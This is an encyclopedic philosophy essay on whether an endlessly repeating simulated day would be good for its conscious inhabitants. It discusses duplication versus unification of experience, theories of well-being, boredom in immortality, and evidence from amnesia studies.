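# Would a simulated day that repeats forever be acceptable to the people living in it?

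## The case to be judged, and what must be settled about it first

The repeating day is a thought experiment in ethics and in the theory of well-being, the study of how well a life goes for the person living it. Conscious people inside a computer simulation live through one good day. When it ends, the simulation resets their world and their minds, including their memories, to that morning's state, and they live the same day again, without end. They never notice the repetition, so they never object to it. A well-known earlier version appears in *The Gay Science* (1882), where Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a demon who announces that you will live your life over innumerable times, with nothing new in it. In the simulated version, somebody built the loop and could stop it, so a judge has to ask both whether the repeating day is good for the people in it and whether anyone wrongs them by running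 it.

An exact loop is a stretch of simulated life that repeats with every event, thought and feeling the same. Each pass through the loop is a run, which here lasts one day. At the end of each run, the reset returns the world and every mind to their starting state. The inhabitants are the conscious people who live in the loop. An outside observer knows that the day repeats but does not live in it.

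### The standard case

The case is a village of 100 conscious people on a Thursday in June. One of them, Ines, wakes at six and has breakfast with her daughter. She spends the morning mending a boat that she plans to launch on Saturday, swims, quarrels with her brother, makes up with him over supper, and falls asleep a little before midnight, pleased with the day and expecting Friday. At midnight the day resets. The hole is back in the boat, the quarrel has not happened, and Ines wakes at six on the same Thursday with exactly the memories she had the previous time.

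The village goes through 1,000 runs, and each is worth 10 units of well-being to Ines, meaning the amount the day would add to her life if it came only once. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure well-being in units. They show how far apart two judges can be while agreeing about every hour of the day. A judge who thinks that each run adds its full worth credits Ines with 10,000 units, and one who thinks that only the first run adds anything credits her with 10.

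The standard case uses 1,000 runs, even though the question is about a day that repeats forever, because endless sums can't be usefully compared. As the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (2023), infinity plus any finite amount is still infinity, so simply adding them up makes an endless series of splendid days equal to an endless series of barely tolerable ones. The 1,000 runs are best thought of as part of a longer series. The standard case doesn't cover what happens after the thousandth midnight, because stopping a loop, or letting people out of one, needs a separate judgement.

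### The facts a judge must fix

The short description leaves several things open, and any of them could change the verdict. One is whether the day repeats exactly. To do so, a simulated day needs the same starting state, the same rules and no new input from outside. *Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002), a paper on the prospects and ethics of simulated lives, calls a simulation active when its subjects' actions flow from their own psychologies, and passive when the program fixes all their experience in advance. An exact loop can still be active. Ines really deliberates about whether to apologise to her brother, and she decides the same way every time because she is the same woman at the same supper.

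If the program draws the afternoon's weather at random, the villagers live through 1,000 different Thursdays and forget each of them. An objection to forgetting still applies to that village, but an objection to repetition mostly doesn't. Some differences are too small to affect anyone's experience. In discussing duplicates of our galaxy, Schwitzgebel suggests an error tolerance of a trillionth of a proton's radius for each particle, and a loop that drifted by so little would count as exact here. His earlier blog post *Duplicating the Universe* (2015) sets stricter conditions for a "true repetition": no memory, no development, and no god watching who remembers the previous round. An observer who counted the village's repetitions would violate the last condition, although nothing would change for Ines. In the standard case, the loop is exact and the observer has no effect on the people inside.

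Dainton separates communal simulations, which several conscious subjects share, from individual ones, in which a single subject moves among figures that have no minds of their own. The standard case is communal, so one run is worth 1,000 units across the village's 100 people, supposing that the day is as good for the others as for Ines. If the simulation were individual, the run would be worth 10 units, and the brother to whom she apologises would have no mind. The standard case also assumes that simulated people can be conscious, which is disputed. Dainton rejects functionalism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of having the right causal organisation, and concludes that conscious software is possible but far from guaranteed. However, he thinks machines acting directly on human brains could produce the same kind of simulated life, so a reader who doubts that software can feel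 anything can imagine 100 sleepers connected to such machines instead of 100 programs.

We first need to settle who chose the loop and who knows about it. Dainton compares two deceptions. Somebody who simulates the whole of human history deceives billions of people for thousands of years of felt time. An overworked person of the 22nd century who chooses to spend two days believing she is living through the Napoleonic wars is just as deluded, but Dainton sees no wrong in it, because the delusion is short, harmless and self-imposed. Her choice makes the moral difference between these cases, though they also differ in length and scale. Choice and length have to be considered separately for a repeating day, since a person might freely choose a delusion that never ends. Operators who know about the reset and hide it are deceiving somebody. If a fault in the machine caused the loop and nobody was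 watching, the inhabitants would have the same false beliefs, but nobody would be deceiving them.

The last fact to settle is what the inhabitants would otherwise have had. If we assume for now that the runs add up, their total of 10,000 units compares poorly with 1,000 fresh days of at least equal quality in which the boat gets launched, but well with 1,000 days of hunger at 2 units each. Some people object to simulated lives on the ground that they are worth less than real ones. Dainton replies that even if they are, they may still be worth living, and so worth creating. This reply compares a simulated life with never existing, so the village's builders can use it only if the inhabitants would otherwise never have lived, and not if they already had lives elsewhere.

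### Four versions

The versions below settle these facts differently. Except in version D, the day is the village Thursday.

- Version A: volunteers. Adults outside the simulation hear exactly what the loop is, including the reset, and choose to enter. The morning state holds no memory of that choice, since otherwise they would wake up knowing where they are. They give up whatever lives they had.
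- Version B: natives. The people come into existence on the first morning, complete with memories of childhoods that nobody lived. They know nothing of the loop and nobody asked them about it, as there was nobody to ask. Without the loop they would not have existed, unless the builders had chosen to give them a world that runs on to Friday.
- Version C: captives. Somebody takes people from ordinary lives, removes their memories, supplies new ones and puts them in the village without their consent. Dainton describes subjects with a replacement psychology as doubly deceived, about their surroundings and about their own minds. He also notes that on some theories of personal identity nobody survives so sudden a break in memory and character. If such a theory is right, C involves something close to killing before the first run begins.
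- Version D: the single moment. There is no village and no day, only one moment of intense pleasure that resets and returns. For the sake of comparison, let the moment contain as much pleasure as the whole of Ines's Thursday, so that whatever separates the two cases has to come from something other than the quantity of pleasure.

Version D comes close to wireheading, which means producing satisfaction by acting directly on whatever registers it, without changing what the satisfaction is about. All the versions somewhat resemble Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experiences they want while they float in a tank.

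### How an endless life becomes a loop

Nobody has built such a village, but anyone who hopes to live forever has a reason to think about it. An immortal with a memory of fixed size must eventually forget old days to make room for new ones, and anything she has completely forgotten can happen again and seem new to her. The alternative is to keep enlarging her mind, until she becomes a being so unlike her present self that she may wonder now why she should care about its future.

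The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made both points in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He also doubted how much fellow-feeling a mind that grew without limit could have, looking back, with the soul it started as. In a 1995 Wired interview, *Singular Visionary*, he again questioned living that long with a mind of human capacity, calling it strange to ask for a lifespan of 10,000 years on those terms.

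Vinge offered this as a judgement about human depth, but for one kind of system, repetition can be proved. Suppose that everything about a simulated world, including its people's memories, is stored in n bits, so the world has at most 2^n different states. Suppose also that the world is closed, meaning that nothing enters from outside, and deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one successor. Because the number of states is finite, the world must return to an earlier state if it runs long enough. Because each state has only one successor, it then repeats the same sequence of states for as long as it runs.

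With n = 10 there are 2^10 = 1,024 states. If we record the state at the start and after each tick of the clock, then after 1,024 ticks we have 1,025 readings but only 1,024 possible states, so at least two readings must match, and the world is in its cycle. At one tick a second this takes at most 17 minutes and 4 seconds, and it may happen much sooner. The cycle uses every state if the rule is "add one, and go back to zero after 1,023", and half of them if the rule is "add two". If a state is its own successor, the cycle has length one and the world has stopped.

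It also follows from the proof that nobody inside would notice the repetition, because their memories are part of the n bits. When the world returns to an earlier state, every memory returns to what it was then, with no trace of the time in between. An exact loop of this kind therefore doesn't need an operator to erase memories at the end of each day.

Random input breaks the argument because a state no longer determines the next one. If a coin toss from outside enters at every tick, state 37 may lead to state 38 on one occasion and to state 912 on another. With only 1,024 states, some must still recur, but their order need not, so the world has no fixed cycle. Over endless time, any stretch of history will almost surely recur if its chance of starting again never falls below some fixed positive level, but it need not recur at regular intervals. A pseudo-random number generator inside the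 program changes nothing, because its own state is part of the n bits. Each added bit of memory delays the cycle by doubling the number of possible states, but only an unending supply of bits can put it off forever, as with the growing mind.

The ceiling on the time before a repeat is very high, which limits what the argument can show. With only 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10^30 states, and a machine that went through a billion of them every second could take about 40 trillion years to return to its starting point. A human memory holds vastly more than 100 bits, so no immortal would be forced into an exact repetition on any timescale worth planning for, and she would have forgotten nearly everything long before then. Still, the result challenges anyone who wants to live forever with a mind of fixed size but finds the village appalling. In a closed and deterministic world, the life they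 want is also a loop, with a very long day. If they object to the village simply because it repeats, the objection applies to that life too. If they object because one day is too short, they need to explain what the extra length adds.

Schwitzgebel argues that repetition could also arise by chance, since the universe is plausibly infinite in extent and duration and, if so, would produce near-duplicates of us without end. He doubts that those duplicates would be us, but he welcomes the prospect, partly because of a thought experiment in which a goldfish has identical experiences on every circuit of its pool and would want to keep swimming.

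### Three accounts of what makes the day good

The figure of 10 units measures how good the day is for Ines but not what makes it good. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for someone, and followers of each would look at different parts of her Thursday.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely for their experiential quality. He illustrates the view with an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. She never finds out, so her pleasures are the same as if she had succeeded, and a hedonist holds that the failure in itself did not reduce her welfare. A hedonist judges the loop by how the day feels to the people living it, including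 the swim, the supper and the sting of the quarrel. These feel the same in run 1,000 as in run 1, and Ines's false belief that Friday is coming does not make her life worse as long as it feels like a true one. Hedonists can still disagree about how much value the repeated days add up to. Ben Bramble defends a version of hedonism on which purely repetitious pleasures add no value to a life, and *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues against it, partly because it may have to treat pleasures and pains unequally.

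Desire theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, whether or not she knows it. Hooker reports that the main argument for it is that many people want more for themselves than pleasant experience, such as knowing the truth even when ignorance would be more comfortable. The main argument against it is that some desires, such as a desire to count all the blades of grass along a street, seem too odd for their fulfilment to be a benefit. A desire theorist would judge the loop by what Ines wants. She wants her breakfast, her swim and peace with her brother, and she gets them in every run. She also wants to launch the boat on Saturday and to see her daughter grow up, and she gets neither while the loop lasts. Those two are harder to count, because the reset removes each desire at midnight and puts an identical one in its place by morning. For each,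 one theorist may count 1,000 frustrated desires and another a single desire frustrated once.

Objective-list theory is the view that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Hooker lists five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. The village offers pleasure, and also friendship if the neighbours are conscious. Achievement is more limited, because Hooker follows Thomas Hurka in ranking extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, and nothing Ines does can extend past midnight. She is also wrong about what is happening to her own life, and Hooker ranks knowledge of important facts about oneself above knowledge of general truths about the world. Hooker takes autonomy to require a variety of important options, choices that reflect one's value judgements, and at least some reflection on those judgements.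 Ines can choose whether to apologise, but none of her options has results that outlast the day, and in version C somebody else may have written the values from which she chooses.

Hooker's test for whether something belongs on the list also applies to the village. He imagines two lives as alike as possible except that one contains more of the candidate good, and asks which is better for the person living it. Suppose Ines could either live her Thursday 1,000 times or live 1,000 different days, each with exactly as much pleasure as that Thursday, with the boat going into the water on the third day. A hedonist who simply adds up pleasures must call the two lives equal. Anyone who prefers the second life for Ines's own sake, and is sure they aren't imagining extra enjoyment in it, has a reason to think the repeating day could leave her short of something other than pleasure.

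## Whether running the same day again produces a second experience

Some judges who credit Ines with only 10 units for 1,000 runs think that a repeated experience is worth nothing. Others think the experience is never repeated, because 1,000 identical runs produce only one experience of Thursday. We need to address this second view first, because we can't add up what the experiences are worth until we know how many there are.

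### Two brains in the same state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two possible answers in *Quantity of experience* (2006). He imagines two atom-for-atom identical brains, either of which would produce a conscious experience if the other did not exist. Duplication is the view that together they produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, while Unification holds that they produce only one. Bostrom leaves aside how many people there are, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, and two people might share one. So we can ask how many Thursdays the villagers experience without first deciding whether the Ines of run 2 is the same person as the Ines of run 1.

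Bostrom argues that the two views differ in more than wording, using the example of somebody who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If the copy will have a pain of its own, she has a strong reason not to make it. On unification, the copy adds no pain, so she has no reason, at least on hedonistic grounds, not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere, and he counts this against unification.

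The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom, like Schwitzgebel, thinks likely. Random physical processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If unification is true, nobody could affect what experiences exist, because every pain we might cause or prevent would exist anyway. The view has odd results even in a smaller universe. Bostrom imagines that your brain starts to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that occurs nowhere else in space and time. It stops at 10:34, when it enters a series of states that some other brain has already been through.

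He also argues that if identical experiences merged into one, we could not trust our measurements in an infinite universe. In such a universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including the false ones. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but occasionally an instrument will show 3.1. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because true readings far outnumber false ones. If identical experiences merged, there would be exactly one experience of each precise kind, and there are presumably as many precise ways of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7. True readings would no longer be in the majority, so our own reading would not be evidence of the actual temperature.

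The ethical argument is weak because it infers what is true from what would be morally intolerable. A defender of unification can answer that the number of pains in the world doesn't depend on our convictions about torture. Bostrom holds that the moral consequences are fair evidence because they give the question part of its content. The argument about instruments is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on moral convictions, but it requires an infinite universe and a rule for reasoning about one's place among observers.

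### The case for one experience

Bostrom could find only one philosopher who had explicitly defended unification, Arnold Zuboff. Bostrom retells a thought experiment from Zuboff (1990) in which two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive identical sensations. Someone swaps matching small pieces of the two brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains at the start, you end up on the other side of the table, though there was no moment at which you crossed it. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could just as well have been two identical streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of brain matter. The swap may raise a puzzle about where you are, but it doesn't establish how many experiences took place.

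Zuboff's comparison of experiences to novels is more helpful than his surgery example. According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, he thinks an experience is like a novel, not like a copy of one. A novel stays one novel however many copies a publisher prints. In the same way, one experience could occur in many brains, or many times in one brain.

Scott Alexander's short story *Answer to Job* (2015) is a popular statement of the same idea. Job asks God why he didn't make a perfectly just and happy universe. God answers that he did, and that making it again would have added nobody, because on a computational theory of identity two people whose experience is entirely bliss are one person. So he made every possible variation on the happy universe, and when those ran out he made universes with some evil in them, including Job's. A creator who reasoned this way would never run Ines's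 Thursday twice, even if that Thursday were worth 10 units and a new day only 1. The story assumes unification without arguing for it. Unification doesn't follow from the idea that minds are computations, since Bostrom accepts a weak form of that idea for most of his paper and still holds that two computers running the same mind have two experiences.

### From copies to reruns

The brains in Bostrom's examples mostly exist side by side, whereas the village's days run one after another on the same machine. *Logical Argument Against Computational Theories* treats copying a conscious state and resetting it as equivalent, on the grounds that repeating a state is like copying it at a later point in spacetime. This working assumption needs checking, because a rerun happens later than the original and reuses its hardware.

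Reusing the hardware makes little difference, since a person can have one headache on Monday and another on Tuesday with the same brain. The difference in date needs more care, though Bostrom's argument from pain carries over easily. If Ines spends her Thursday with an abscessed tooth, an operator about to start run 2 is in much the same position as somebody about to copy a brain in pain. Bostrom also applies unification across time when he mentions identical brains that may have existed millions of years ago.

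A defender of unification could try to limit the view to experiences that happen simultaneously. All 1,000 runs would then count separately, and the view wouldn't apply to the loop. But suppose that two computers run the village Thursday and the second starts a millisecond after the first. Under the limited view, that delay would turn one experience of Ines's day into two. It's hard to believe that so short a delay could add a whole day of feeling. Also, if the computers were far enough apart, observers moving at different speeds could disagree about whether they had started together, and so about how many experiences there were.

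Unification is more consistent if it ignores dates altogether. On this version, the villagers are still conscious in run 2. Ines tastes her breakfast, but her tasting it in run 1 and in run 2 is one and the same experience. Neither run is more real than the other. If an operator cancelled run 1 but still carried out run 2, no experience would be lost, and carrying out both would produce no more experience than carrying out one.

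The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats a similar case as an open question in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* He asks whether a computer that simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote of the results, only to guard against errors, creates three copies of your consciousness, and whether it matters if the three are in different centuries. He also asks whether, if a computer undoes a simulation by running it backwards, the simulated brain has the same thoughts a second time, has them in some different way, or never had any. The method of resetting the village could therefore matter. Reloading a saved copy of the morning would add nothing between runs, but running the program in reverse might take the villagers back through Thursday every night.

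Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must continually amplify tiny physical fluctuations into records that cannot be undone, though he doesn't claim to know that this is correct. A brain might then be impossible to copy exactly, and so impossible to reset exactly. If so, no conscious person could live in an exact loop, and the question of how many experiences the loop contains would not arise.

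### Does a different date make a different experience?

The identity of indiscernibles, a principle usually associated with Leibniz, holds that things with all their properties in common are one thing. Run 7 and run 8 feel exactly alike from the inside, so the principle may seem to favour unification, the view that they are a single experience.

Under the identity of indiscernibles, things that are alike in every respect are one thing. Whether this principle makes two runs of the day a single experience depends on which respects count. If place in the sequence counts, run 7 and run 8 differ, because six runs come before one and seven before the other, so the principle doesn't apply to them. If only the inner character of an experience counts, the principle does make them one. However, many philosophers reject that stronger form, because a universe containing nothing but two exactly similar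 iron spheres would seem to contain two spheres. Anyone who applies the strong form to experiences has assumed that identical runs produce a single experience, without giving a reason for it.

The principle is more convincing for a loop in which time itself is circular, so that midnight leads back to the very same six o'clock at which Ines woke. With no first run and no clock outside, nothing would distinguish one Thursday from the next, and it would be natural to say that there was only one Thursday. The village is different because it has a first run and its builders get older while it repeats.

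The difference in date therefore makes the runs separate events, but not necessarily separate experiences, since a defender of unification already accepts that the computer ran twice. Two printings of a novel in different years are also separate events, yet there is only one novel. The two sides disagree about whether to count experiences like novels or like printings, and the difference in date doesn't settle that. The best reason to count them like printings is practical. When we try to prevent pain, we want to stop it from occurring, and run 2 is another occasion on which it occurs.

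### The thick computer

Some people reject both answers because they doubt that there is a definite number of copies. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a blog post, calls this the Ignore-Copies view and traces an argument for it to Mihnea Maftei. Suppose that a computer made of dominoes, which is possible in principle, is having a conscious experience. Somebody saws every domino in half, so that the left halves and the right halves each form a working computer. Are there now two minds? If somebody instead works through the program with pencil and paper, does she create a second mind by drawing every stroke twice, or by using a thicker pencil? If nothing clearly separates one thick computer from two thin ones, the argument goes, then the number of copies is not well defined and so can't matter morally.

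Bostrom's paper contains an answer. He takes a computer made of copper wires and turns it into two computers in stages:

1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane dividing each wire lengthwise, which no current happens to cross.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the place of that plane.
4. We move the two halves far apart.

If duplication is true, there is one experience at the first stage and two at the last. The second must appear when the insulation is added, because imagining a plane through the wires changes nothing physical, and moving the halves apart only separates computers that already work independently. Before the insulation is added, current could get past an obstacle in the upper half of a wire by flowing through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would have to work alone, and different inputs would make the two computers behave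 differently. A double-thickness wire without insulation is therefore part of one computer, which supports one mind. The same test distinguishes the thicker pencil from the sawn dominoes, provided that each set of halves can fall without the other.

This answer implies that adding insulation could double the amount of pain in a circuit. That seems strange, because the same current flows in the same places before and after, and the insulation changes only what would have happened if something had gone wrong. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* offers a more modest account, on which what we call "experience" in such cases reflects the ways a computer can interact with the world. For example, an experimenter can offer two bets to two separate computers, but only one after merging them.

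By Bostrom's test, successive runs are separate, because the operators could make it rain in run 8 without changing run 7. But a version of the thick-computer puzzle arises for repetition in time. Suppose a machine carries out every elementary step twice before going on to the next. Most people would call this a single Thursday, run slowly. We could then lengthen the repeated unit to a second of village life, a minute, an hour, and finally the whole day, which gives two runs of the loop. If duplication is right, extra experience must appear somewhere in this series.

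In Bostrom's treatment of partly doubled circuits, doubling a single logic gate adds no experience, because one gate is too simple to support any. Doubling a larger part of the circuit for long enough adds a second copy of whatever experience that part could have supported on its own. By the same reasoning, a repeated stretch of time adds experience once it is long enough to contain some. Nobody knows exactly how long that is, but a day that includes breakfast, a swim and a quarrel is surely long enough.

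### Fractions of an experience

Some cases between one computer and two depend on more than how much of the circuit is duplicated. For example, the insulation might leak, letting signals through at random. Bostrom shows that the same difficulty arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. If a logic gate gives the correct output 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 such gates will work without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. When it does, it goes through exactly the same states as a reliable machine, but partly by luck.

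We can imagine a series of machines, from ones with perfectly reliable gates to ones whose gates produce pure noise, and consider only the runs that happen to come out right. With perfectly reliable gates, the program runs and the experience exists, but with pure noise there is only a coincidence that looks like a program. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. He also rules out that only part of the experience goes missing, because every part depends on equally unreliable gates. He concludes that the quantity of experience must decline gradually. A machine could produce, say, 0.85 of an experience that feels exactly like a whole one. If the experience were painful, it would contain less pain in the same sense that one person suffering involves less pain than two people suffering identically.

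If the village ran on such hardware, its 1,000 runs would contain 850 Thursdays' worth of experience. Bostrom points out that unreliable parts raise the problem of fractional experience even when there is only one computer, so giving up duplication would not avoid it. He also allows that we might call it indeterminate whether the program ran, and use the fractions to describe such cases more precisely. Modern computers make so few errors that a village on an ordinary machine would get almost all of its 1,000 days.

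### The reply from quantum branching

The blog post that describes the Ignore-Copies view also gives a reason to doubt it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a measurement has two possible results, both occur, each in its own branch of the world, and each branch contains a copy of the experimenter. Supporters of the interpretation then have to explain why she should expect one result with a probability of, say, two thirds and the other with a probability of one third, as experiments confirm. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll base their explanation on the moment after the measurement but before she sees the result, when her two copies are in the same conscious state and each can wonder which branch she is in. That question makes no sense on the Ignore-Copies view, so someone who holds the view can't use their explanation.

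A related explanation derives the quantum probabilities from what a rational agent would choose. The post illustrates how this conflicts with the Ignore-Copies view through an example in which 12 computers have the same experience and either eight or six of them can be rewarded. The reasoning that yields the quantum probabilities also favours rewarding eight, while on the Ignore-Copies view the two options are equally good.

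The reply is suggestive but not strong. It depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics and on particular derivations of its probabilities, and the post's author still thinks a better derivation might reconcile the two views. A more damaging point came up in the comments. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, every computation that would fit on a decent computer happens in some branch, because random quantum events will have written the program there. Anyone who ignores copies would then have to say that nothing we do to simulated minds makes any difference, which is the conclusion Bostrom drew about unification in an infinite universe. The post's author accepted this.

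### Counting minds and counting experiences

Counting minds has become a practical problem in recent work on AI systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) distinguishes the number of individuals from the amount of computation, and notes that individuals are hard to count when people can clone or fork them. After a thousand runs of the village, the amount of computation has grown a thousandfold, but there are still 100 individuals if each villager stays the same person. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, counts agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Ines has the same bundle in every run, so she would count as one agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is about which processes in a language model belong to the same mind when the model holds many conversations on many machines. We can't use any of these methods to work out how many times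 Ines feels her Thursday, because one mind can have many experiences.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) comes closer to the question and supports duplication. It holds that two separate systems with the organisation that consciousness requires are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person. But similar brains differ in many details, and defenders of unification make their claim only about identical brains, so the comparison won't persuade them.

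### "They can't tell the runs apart, so there is only one"

Many people reach the lower count by a shorter argument, which doesn't work. Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks readers to imagine that humanity lives in 100 identical simulations whose owners are running out of money. The owners can shut down 99 and keep one, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options save one simulation on average, but Dai and several people who replied prefer to keep one for certain. One of them argued that doubling the number of copies adds no pleasure, because the copied mind can't notice the doubling.

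Ines can't notice that run 8 repeats earlier runs, but it doesn't follow that there is only one experience. To notice two experiences, she would have to compare them, and the reset removes her access to the earlier one. Suppose a patient has a minute of toothache, forgets it entirely, and then has another minute exactly like it. She can't report that it happened twice, but that is because she forgot the first minute, and we can't infer from it how much pain there was. Ines would fail to notice run 8 whether there were eight experiences or one, so her failure isn't evidence for either view.

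Dai's preference is not good evidence for unification either, because someone who believed in 100 separate experiences might still refuse to risk the end of everything. Dai asks in the discussion whether the preference reflects a belief that the copies share one experience or an ethical view that two identical experiences are not twice as valuable as one. Anyone judging the village should ask the same question, because only the belief concerns how many experiences there are.

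### A thousand good days and a thousand painful ones

Suppose the Thursday with the abscessed tooth is worth minus 10 units to Ines and the good one is worth 10. The table shows the total value that 1,000 runs would create for her if each separate experience counts in full.

| View | 1,000 good runs | 1,000 painful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Duplication, on hardware that yields 0.85 of an experience per run | 8,500 | −8,500 |
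| Unification of simultaneous experiences only | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Unification across time | 10 | −10 |
| Ignore-Copies | 10 | −10 |
| Unification across time, if the same day already exists elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who uses unification to dismiss the reruns but still credits the builders with the first day. In an infinite universe, the reasoning that reduces 10,000 to 10 also reduces 10 to zero. Together with the argument about instruments, this makes duplication the more plausible view, even though it implies that there can be fractions of an experience and that a strip of insulation can double a pain.

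The painful village is the better test, because few people object to the idea that repeating a happy day adds no happiness. After the first run, an operator can switch the machine off or run the day of Ines's toothache another 999 times. If unification across time is true, switching it off spares her no suffering. If duplication is true, it prevents 9,990 units of suffering. An operator who gave duplication only a one in ten chance of being true, and who weighed outcomes by their probability, would still expect switching it off to prevent 999 units, almost 100 times the suffering in the first day.

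## Whether repetition that nobody inside can notice harms them

If duplication is right, the villagers have 1,000 experiences of Thursday, each of them pleasant, and nobody complains. The repetition could still be bad for them if it bored them, harmed them without their feeling it, kept them from carrying out their plans for Friday, or killed them every midnight. Most people raise boredom first, though it is the weakest of these objections.

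### Boredom needs a memory

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that an endless life must become tedious. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for 300 years. Everything that could matter to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become cold and indifferent, and she finally refuses the next dose and dies.

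Williams thought any of us would end up like her. His argument rests on what he calls categorical desires, which give someone a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book usually counts, but wanting a painless visit to the dentist next spring doesn't, because it matters to you only if you are going to be alive anyway. He argued that an immortal whose character stays the same will eventually satisfy or exhaust her categorical desires and have nothing to live for. If her character changed so much that new desires kept arising, he doubted she would have any reason now to look forward to being that person. Gorman reinterprets the argument to protect it from common objections, but thinks even its best version supports only a weaker conclusion. A few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

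John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures, according to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020). Some pleasures are self-exhausting. Once you have proved to yourself that you can swim out to the buoy, you may not want to prove it again. Others, such as food and music, keep their appeal as long as we space them out and don't repeat them mechanically. In *On Living Forever* (1985), Bricker says he wants Thai food this week, next week and the week after, and writes of such pleasures, "the more, the better".

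Both sides assume that an immortal's past continues to affect her. Elina is tired of life because the effects of living for 300 years have accumulated. In run 1,000, Ines has lived through no more than she had in run 1, and she wants to see her daughter grow up just as keenly. Fischer says pleasures need to be spaced out because appetite takes time to recover, but the reset restores it at once. The reset even makes self-exhausting pleasures repeatable. If Thursday were the day Ines first dared to swim out to the buoy, it would be her first time in every run. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a similar reply to Williams, in which an immortal could "recycle" her categorical desires by forgetting that she had satisfied them.

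*Must immortality be boring?*, from the philosophy podcast Mortality Matters, objects that this treats boredom as a mere side effect, which forgetfulness could cure as a drug might. On its reading of Williams, the good things in a life eventually run out, whatever the person feels about it. But it's hard to say what has run out in the village, since Ines has as much to live for in each run as in the one before. Someone might still think her breakfast is worth less because identical breakfasts came before it, but that would make the reruns less valuable, not tedious. Ines can also still be bored, as she is when she finds a neighbour's story dull at the same moment in each run.

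We also have reason to distrust our sense of how dull the village must be. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies, with 3,356 participants in all, of how people feel about repeating an experience. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once. Some participants then predicted how much they would enjoy a repeat, while others did the activity again and rated it. The predictions were too low in all three studies, even where enjoyment did fall.

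O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, describes the museum study in more detail. His assistants stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit in Chicago and sent some of them straight back through. Everyone rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7. The people who went round again enjoyed both visits equally, while those who only imagined a second visit expected it to be worse, according to *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, a summary from his business school, Chicago Booth. In a later study of filmed city walks, 92% of participants chose a new city over a repeat, and most were willing to give up part of their pay, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat.

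These results don't show that people would enjoy an exact loop. O'Brien found that repeats were better than expected because people noticed things they had missed, but Ines can never notice anything in run 2 that she missed in run 1. His explanation of the mistaken forecasts does apply to the village. People who imagine a repeat replay the parts they remember, which makes the whole thing seem stale. An outside observer who pictures the thousandth Thursday does the same, and then attributes the staleness to Ines, who remembers none of the earlier runs.

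### Why forgetting would not be enough

The answer to the objection about boredom has so far been that Ines forgets, but studies of people with amnesia show that forgetting an event does not undo all its effects. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied patients who had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and could form no lasting memories of events. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, they showed the patients sad film clips on one day and funny ones on another, and asked how they felt before the clips, immediately afterwards and 20 to 30 minutes later.

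The study compared only five patients with five healthy people. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that five to ten minutes after the clips, the healthy group remembered six to eight times as much about them as the patients did. One patient, who had wept for several minutes, could not recall any details, yet she stayed sad for well over half an hour. All five patients' emotions outlasted their memories. Their sadness also lasted longer than the healthy group's, and Feinstein suggests that this was because they could not work out why they were sad. Merel Kindt, who studies fearful memories, pointed out that he could have tested this idea by telling the patients the reason.

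Some effects of forgotten events last much longer than a mood. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with people who have profound amnesia, reviews evidence that such patients can still acquire skills and learn which experiences are good or bad for them. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes an old experiment in which Claparède shook an amnesic patient's hand with a pin hidden between his fingers. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand, though she had no memory of the pin.

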